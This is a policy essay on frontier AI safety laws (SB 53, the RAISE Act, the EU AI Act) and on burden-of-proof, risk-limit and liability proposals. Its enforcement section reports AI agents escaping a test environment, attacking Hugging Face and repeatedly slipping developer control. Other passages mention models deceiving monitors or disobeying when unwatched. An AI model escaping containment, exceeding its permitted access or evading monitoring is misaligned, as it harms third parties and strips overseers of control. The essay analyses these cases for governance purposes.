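Developers can obey the same statute without the antitrust risk they would face if they agreed among themselves to slow down. California, New York and the European Union have each made safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents, a legal requirement. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the frameworks of Anthropic and eleven other companies as a foundation for all three laws. The case for stricter mandates would be much weaker if these laws stopped developers from relaxing their promises under competitive pressure.

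### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights.

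The framework has to address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The law excludes information that a model gives out if people could get it elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. A rival's careless release therefore can't reduce the risks a company must address, which was possible under Meta's first framework.

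Under SB 53, developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Publishing a safety report late used to draw only criticism, but it can now break the law. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think a week before publishing its report. Whether Google had to publish the report by the release date depends partly on whether the update was substantial, and SB 53 leaves it to each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that.

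New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS, the original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to replace the bill's text with that of California's law or veto it. The compromise, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law and omits the ban on releasing such models.

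California had also dropped stricter rules. Its governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that a draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, does require independent audits of compliance, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

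The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU. It presumes such risk when training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write and implement a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, still has to satisfy Article 55 by other means.

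| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Usually above 10^25 operations |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Under the code, implement it and show it to the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
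| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

Penalties can be much larger in Europe than in California. California's $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that must follow a framework there. The European maximum for a company with annual revenue of $30 billion is $900 million.

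### What happens when a company weakens its framework

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside testers will spend 100 hours trying to defeat a model's biological safeguards before the model is released. A rival releases a stronger model, and the company decides to launch its own on 2 March without the test. If it leaves the framework unchanged, it breaks its promise, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53. If it instead changes the framework on 1 March to require only ten hours of testing by its own staff, the law gives it until 31 March to publish the new version with a justification.

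The law does not define what counts as a good reason, so a company could justify the change by saying that no competitor runs such a test. The law also gives no official the power to refuse or delay the change. The ten topics are a minimum only in that a framework must discuss them. For example, a company must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but it may apparently answer that it rarely uses any.

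On 2 March the company would still have to disclose in its transparency report how far outside evaluators had taken part, so an attentive reader might notice the change before the company explained it. A prosecutor could also argue that a developer must comply with the framework on its website, which on 2 March was still the old one. The law is unclear on this point. But DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law also leaves "material modification" undefined, so the company itself initially decides whether it has to announce a change.

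If the framework contains a competitor clause, the company can use it to lower its safeguards and remain in compliance, so it may not need to modify the framework. Such clauses are older than these laws. Williams and Freund found that even Anthropic's first policy had an escape clause for extreme emergencies, and that the second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

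The result would be much the same in New York. Developers there must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, which would make an evasive answer harder to defend, but the 30-day rule is identical. The state has set up an office called DIGIT within its Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can write regulations and might require companies to submit their frameworks. Chip Dispatch reports that a new research centre at Binghamton, with $55 million in funding, will help DIGIT review them. Reviewers could embarrass a company that had weakened its framework, but the Act doesn't allow them to reject the framework.

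*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul has suggested the state could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch". However, the Act authorises DIGIT to implement its existing provisions and to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. A rule requiring a particular safeguard would probably face a court challenge. Large developers must also register before operating a frontier model in the state. The registration form mainly collects ownership and contact details, although the requirement sounds like a licence.

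If the company had signed the EU's code, it would have to record its reasons for the change and send the new framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. The code requires frameworks to cover more than the American laws do. Signatories must consider four risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), define measurable tiers of risk and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

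The AI Act itself constrains companies more, since Article 55 requires them to reduce systemic risks whatever their frameworks allow. The Commission can evaluate a model and, under Article 93, ask the company to add safeguards or to restrict or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses. Of the three laws, only the EU's lets a regulator penalise a company that has followed its own framework exactly but done too little to reduce risk. However, a framework doesn't need the Commission's approval in advance, so the Commission would usually have to find the danger before it could act.

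### One document for the law, another for promises

A company can also avoid turning a promise into a legal duty by keeping it in a document separate from its official framework, as OpenAI openly does. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

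OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal document, is vaguer than its voluntary framework in several places where a firm promise would be burdensome. It leaves out the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it applies "in some cases" to models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI writes that it "may" consult outside experts. It describes its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment". A prosecutor would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken rules this vague.

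Yet the legal document is firmer in one respect. It has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's competitor clause, and it bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless the company adds enough safeguards. Since OpenAI sets those levels, it could still take rivals into account when it applies the rule.

There are good reasons to keep two documents. The laws and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework define severe harm differently. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while OpenAI's is thousands. A company may also promise more in a document that can't lead to a fine, and some of those promises may be worth having. But keeping the documents separate means that SB 53's duty to comply may not cover the most demanding promises.

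SB 53 might still cover OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that description. OpenAI has also written that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", which would help a prosecutor who wanted to treat them as one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

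Anthropic has made the same division. Williams and Freund report that it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, shortly before it dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change. If the compliance framework was Anthropic's only framework in the legal sense, the law did not cover changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the Responsible Scaling Policy counted too, Anthropic had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both immediately. A pause promise would have remained binding only if it had been in the compliance framework, and only until Anthropic changed that document as well.

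This is the clearest case so far of a developer withdrawing a burdensome promise while such a law was in force. The law may have affected how Anthropic withdrew it, since a company that must justify changes to one framework may get used to justifying changes to the other. But Anthropic was already publishing notes on its revisions long before the law existed.

### Enforcement so far

The first dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both SB 53 and its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that it had clarified the framework's meaning in the model's safety report. If companies can do that, they can largely avoid the 30-day rule by changing what a framework means without changing its words. A court might not accept the argument. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework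 can still be liable for failing to follow it. But only the state's attorney general can bring such a case, so a watchdog that finds a breach can do no more than complain.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI. His office was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry was complying with California law (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). At about the same time, on 30 September, Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quoted him as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

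On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that the company had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also accuses the company of losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major developer had identified.

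The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The choice makes sense because SB 53 provides only a fine of up to $1 million for breaching a framework, whereas the older laws let the Attorney General ask a judge to order OpenAI to stop its risky tests. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

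The incident may not have been reportable under SB 53. Loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that physically harms nobody must qualify on other grounds, for example that the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York has copied these definitions. The EU code defines reportable incidents more broadly and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

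New York is still building its capacity to enforce the RAISE Act. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and opened registration on 10 November. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the Act and other AI safety laws, and the unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Large developers will pay an annual share of the state's oversight costs, which gives DIGIT a source of money that doesn't depend on their goodwill.

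### Do these laws slow a race?

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw the law as a first step toward transparency, and that Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. Supporters can point out that a developer now risks a lawsuit as well as bad press if it breaks a precise promise, and that it can no longer legally abandon one without saying so. xAI was months late with its voluntary framework but finished the one the law required on time. The law also bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general, and these employees are the most likely to know of violations.

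In an assurance game, this visibility could help companies restrain themselves, because each would learn within about a month that a rival had rewritten its framework. But the laws tell rivals little about each other's unreleased models, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies stop pacing when they can hide those from each other. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal models, by default every three months, but the state must keep them confidential. Incident reports are confidential too, and from 2027 California will publish only anonymous totals. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would inform more officials, but not the companies deciding whether to slow down.

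The main objection to these laws is that each developer still sets its own standard, so competitive pressure can lead developers to write weaker promises instead of breaking stronger ones. OpenAI's legal framework is vaguer than its voluntary one, which is consistent with the objection, but lawyers tend to write cautiously even when a company has no competitors. The changes since January 2026 have been mixed. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, while Google strengthened its framework in April. Researchers could test the objection by counting the precise, checkable promises in each company's legal and voluntary documents every year. If the objection is right, such promises should gradually disappear from the legal documents, especially at companies that have fallen behind their competitors.

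Legislators could make it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks without judging any framework themselves. For example, they could keep the old framework binding until the new one had been public for 90 days. The company that changed its testing rule on 1 March would then have to run the 100-hour test or wait until 30 May to launch, and by then its customers might have moved to the rival. Competitors would also learn of the change before it took effect. The rule would need an exception for changes that make a framework stricter, and companies would no doubt disagree with regulators about which changes qualified. It also wouldn't strengthen a framework that was weak from the start.

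### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

The state laws might not last. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that Hochul signed the Act soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can preempt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Barmann reported that a comprehensive federal bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November 2026.

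Companies that operate nationally can fairly complain that state rules differ, but California and New York have removed much of the conflict by adopting nearly the same text. The main differences are that New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires registration. Both states would also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard once their officials designate one.

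The effect of federal preemption on companies' safety commitments depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A federal copy of SB 53 would leave developers as free to rewrite their frameworks as they are now, but it would probably end Illinois's audits. If Congress overrode the state laws and required nothing comparable, American developers could again break their frameworks without violating any US law written to enforce them. The EU's rules would still apply to models they offered in the EU, and general laws against deception and public nuisance would still apply unless Congress overrode those too.

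## Rules that require every developer to prove safety first

Under a burden-of-proof rule, a regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas disclosure laws let each developer set its own standard. A company could not save time by skipping the proof, because it could not legally proceed without it.

Developers would still compete, but the first with a convincing safety case could release first, so money spent on understanding a model could bring its release forward instead of delaying it. A uniform speed limit like the one in Gan's model offers no such reward. The incentive to release first might also lead a company that discovered a better way to prove safety to keep it secret, because its rivals could not release comparable models without it.

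### What a developer would have to show

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule of this kind for the most capable AI systems. Regulators would list the main dangers and set the highest acceptable probability for each. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that catches society unprepared. These limits have no stated time period, and it is unclear whether they apply to each model or each company. If the 1 in 1,000 limit applied separately to each model and the industry released 50 models a year, the combined chance of such a shock could reach about 5 per cent a year.

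A developer could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. In one behavioural test, a novice trains a system to do a task, and an expert checks whether it learned the task or learned to tell the novice what they wanted to hear. Behaviour alone is weak evidence, because models can sometimes recognise a test. The paper therefore suggests a harder test, in which a developer receives perhaps 100 models, some of which disobey instructions when they infer that nobody is watching. All of them answer the test questions identically, so the developer must find the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. Evidence about training might include mathematical proofs that a system will stay within certain limits.

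The company itself would also have to be trustworthy, so regulators could examine its security, safety culture and emergency plans. Nuclear regulators already demand proof in advance. According to Wasil and colleagues, an applicant must show that core damage in a US reactor design is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

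### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project proposed a similar rule in August 2026. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate how much existential risk a company was about to create. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month.

A company close to the limit could slow down or make its work safer, for example by choosing a training method that was ten times less efficient but less risky, or by withdrawing a model after catching it trying to influence its successor. A limit on computing power would give the company no reason to take either of these safety measures.

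At a limit of 1 per cent a month each, three companies would together have a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. Six would have a 64 per cent chance over the same period, so a regulator that wanted to hold total risk steady would have to lower each company's limit whenever another company joined the race. The AI Futures Project points out that aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It suggested such a high limit for AI because it doubted that the United States could get the risk much lower while staying ahead of China.

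Wasil and colleagues' example limit for loss of control is a thousand times lower than the risk this proposal would allow one company in a single month. The two proposals share a design but could have nearly opposite effects, because this one would permit development at great risk and theirs would probably stop it. Supporters of a burden-of-proof rule therefore also have to decide how much risk it should allow.

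The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk limit the best option but would start with simpler rules. One is a temporary pause. Another would require companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to serving customers and 25 per cent to published safety research. A third would let companies use a model for AI research only once it is at least nine months old. Auditors can measure chip use and a model's age more easily than they can estimate the chance of a takeover.

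### Proposals in Washington

Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 includes a similar waiting period. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A waiting period does not shift the burden of proof to developers, because it ends on a fixed date regardless of what anyone has learned about the model.

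Amodei's June proposal for outside testing comes closer to such a rule, but it is unclear whether an inconclusive test would stop a release. He wrote that government should block models that do not meet high standards of safety, which could include a model with inconclusive results. But he also wrote that government should be able to block models found to present unacceptable risks, and an inconclusive test would not meet that condition.

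In July 2026, a group led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill in the House, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much from the state disclosure laws, including the 30 days a company has to justify a change to its framework. It goes further than those laws by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks and by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The verifier would examine models that a company used only internally, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

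The bill considers safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expected a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and saw a 5 per cent chance that it would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The model would pass because the expected loss would be $50 billion, but its risk would be 5,000 times the example limit that Wasil and colleagues give for biological weapons.

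These provisions set up continuing inspection, whereas a burden-of-proof rule requires approval in advance. The bill lets a developer publish its risk assessment on the day it releases a model. The verifier requirement also has a gap, because it applies only to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A company that spent $20 billion trying to build superintelligence but sold nothing would need no verifier. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

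Senate negotiators considered going further. A draft reported in mid-September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. A single objection defeats such a request, so the result does not show how many senators opposed the bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Another Warner bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release (PolicyRisk,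 *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). An older bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models (Legisletter, *S. 2938*, 2025).

The most demanding bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The approval requirement is close to a rule that developers must prove safety first, but the ban on superintelligence would remain even if a developer could prove its system safe.

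The scope of the ban therefore depends on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A court might decide that some models already on sale fit that description, and the ban would then leave little for the department to approve.

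The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises to stop or pause, and claims that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back them up. The office overlooks OpenAI's costly pause in August, but all three companies have weakened such pledges.

The proposals run roughly from the least to the greatest shift in the burden of proof:

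| Proposal | What it would demand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A published risk assessment and, for the largest companies, regular review by a verifier | In House committee |
| Hawley's bill | Federal tests of the most powerful models | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care, with government power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
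| Amodei's plan | Outside tests, government power to block models, and a wait before a new model helps build the next | Company proposal |
| AI Futures Project's limit | Assessed risk below a monthly maximum | Think-tank proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Federal approval for advanced AI, and no superintelligence at all | Introduced in September 2026 |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and their leaders have joined calls for legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump has dismissed such calls, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

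### How large a fine would have to be

A burden-of-proof rule ends the race only if breaking it does not pay. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, racing gains a developer one point whatever its rival does. If a racer faces a fine *F* with probability *p*, the rule deters racing when

*pF* > 1.

If punishment is certain, any fine above one point is enough. If the chance is one in four, the fine must exceed four points.

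To put this in dollars, suppose that a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion could gain 1 per cent of that, or $300 million, by releasing a model a month before it had proved the model safe. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion. If the rule carried the same penalties as existing laws and bills, a single violation that lasted 30 days would cost the company much less:

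| Source of the penalty | Maximum fine | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, for breaking its disclosure and audit rules | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | $225 million |

The company would earn $250,000 in less than five minutes. Even a developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would gain $5 million on the same assumption, so the fine would have to exceed $20 million, twenty times California's maximum. Hawley's bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day, so its penalties could be much larger.

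The chance of detection depends on what the rule covers. Public releases are visible to everyone, so a regulator would almost certainly notice if a company released a model without proving it safe, and a fine of a little over $300 million would be enough to deter this. A court order to withdraw the product might work better, because it would remove most of the gain. The FRONTIER Act lets the Attorney General seek such orders for breaches of its disclosure and audit rules. But a company can hide a training run or a model that only its own staff use, and it keeps what it learned even if it pays a fine. Rules on training therefore need inspectors inside the company, larger penalties or both.

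Sanders and Casar would punish companies with what they call the corporate death penalty, and individuals with up to 20 years in prison. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was seeking this autumn, a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction is an expected loss of $1.4 billion. But prosecutors might hesitate to destroy a company that provides essential services, and executives who expected this would fear the penalty less. Prison is a more credible threat because it punishes the people who make the decision, and they cannot pass the sentence on to shareholders.

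These figures assume that racing brings an ordinary commercial advantage, not power over the government that collects the fine.

### Foreign rivals

A domestic rule can apply equally to all American companies and still leave them racing against companies abroad. Amodei gives this as a reason against halting AI development entirely, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

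The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has time to spare. It estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind but would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they rely heavily on American models and methods. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from a state determined to steal them, so racing could give China advanced models soon after American companies built them. A slower pace would leave time to improve security. China might also adopt similar rules for its own safety.

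These are good arguments for a temporary slowdown, but they do not make the rule stable. The AI Futures Project would let the government relax the risk limit if China sped up. This is like the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework, except that a country would use it instead of a company. Such a law could end the race among American companies, but the race between countries would still determine how much risk everyone runs.

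An agreement between governments would address that problem more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one. According to the paper, the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but they do not yet have the political will to do so.

### Who would write and apply the standard

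Leading developers have many opportunities to shape the rules. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation, one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* observes that Washington was looking for a federal approach and a frontier developer offered a complete one. The blueprint included turning recent state laws into a national standard. OpenAI's policy chief argued for such a standard again in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). It would cost new competitors more than companies that already comply with the state laws.

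Investors seemed untroubled by Amodei's proposals. Parekh cites the Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei published them. Investors may have thought the rules would protect the company's lead, or they may have been relieved that its own six-week delay was not longer, but one morning's trading is weak evidence for either explanation.

Leading developers would find a strict burden-of-proof rule harder to exploit than a rule about paperwork, because the most capable model is usually the hardest to prove safe. The leader would therefore be the first to build a model it couldn't prove safe. It would still have more money and staff to prepare a safety case, so a regulator could help smaller companies by publishing the evidence behind successful cases.

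Regulators may also lack the skill to judge such evidence. In his June essay, Amodei accepts that regulators often know too little to weigh complicated costs and benefits, and that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is hard to control. In 2023 and 2024, he thought these were good reasons to require only disclosure, but he now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill avoids much of the problem by giving technical decisions to outside experts. A market for verifiers could attract former engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry.

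But a developer would choose its own verifier under the bill, so verifiers might compete by being lenient. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this, and a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. That threat works best for problems that are discovered before they cause a disaster. The AI Futures Project's plan offers better protection because the government would choose several assessors and every company would face the same ones.

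A government could also abuse its power to judge safety. It might block a company whose executives had criticised the president and approve a friendlier rival that presented the same evidence. Amodei would limit the blocking power to four dangers and add safeguards against favouritism. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own risk limit is especially vulnerable to a malicious government, because outsiders could rarely prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A fixed limit on compute would be a cruder measure of danger but harder to abuse.

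### A standard that nobody can meet

A rule that requires developers to prove safety first would amount to a ban if no company could prove that its models were safe enough. This could easily happen, because very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a failure is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. A developer could run that many tests of whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, though real criminals would try methods the testers had not considered. Nobody can run even one realistic trial of whether an AI system would take over the world, so the probability that a safety case gives for such dangers would be an expert's opinion.

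Advocates can answer that this is the purpose of the rule, because nobody should build a system until someone can show that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They can add that the lack of proof comes from the technology and not from the law. Wasil and colleagues likewise treat poor understanding of a system as a source of risk. The advocates' reply is persuasive if delay does little harm, but it is weaker if AI would soon have cured diseases or if a less careful country would have built the same system. A ban with no foreseeable end would also be hard to enforce, since it gives companies more reason to lobby, cheat or move abroad.

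A regulator could begin with a limit that careful companies can meet and lower it as safety research improves. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a limit of 1 per cent a month could be extremely difficult to meet during rapid progress, because companies would need plans for surprises such as a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected. A limit that companies can meet may therefore be far higher than the public would accept if it understood the number.

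### Whether laws also give way under competition

Governments compete for investment and military advantage, so they may weaken safety laws for the same reasons that companies weaken promises. In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, but he also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to developers of very large models but are much lighter. This suggests he cared more about the burden on companies than about the size of the models. New York's governor likewise insisted that the RAISE Act drop its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

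In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months as part of a package to reduce burdens on business. The proposal kept the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models in place. The delay would mostly help ordinary companies that use AI, so it suggests that the EU is worried about its economy more than it suggests that the EU has joined a race between frontier developers.

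Appeals to competition do not always succeed. In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the measure necessary to stay ahead of America's adversaries, StateScoop reported. Microsoft and Meta also supported it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

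California and New York weakened their rules before enacting them, while the EU only proposed to postpone part of a law it had already passed. Competition may therefore make a burden-of-proof rule hard to pass but not easy to repeal. Anthropic could drop its pause commitment by publishing a new document, but a government has to win votes in public to repeal a law.

### Liability instead of permission

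A government could let developers release models without permission and make them pay for any harm. A developer usually knows its model better than a regulator does, and liability would give it a reason to use that knowledge. Harmless models would face no delay, and no official would have to choose an acceptable level of risk. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage, a company that expected to pay in full would be willing to spend up to $50 million to eliminate that risk.

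The argument fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. With assets of only $5 billion, the same company would spend no more than $5 million. Compulsory insurance would help with large accidents but not with a catastrophe that destroyed the insurers and the courts. Liability would also not reduce the prize for winning the race, which is why the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model is one in three even with perfect liability.

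OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would restrict when people could sue AI developers over events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A company that seeks such protection cannot consistently argue that liability makes mandates unnecessary.

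A company that had proved to a regulator that its model was safe would have a better claim to protection from liability. But if approval ended its liability, the company would have less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed, or to withdraw the model if it found one.
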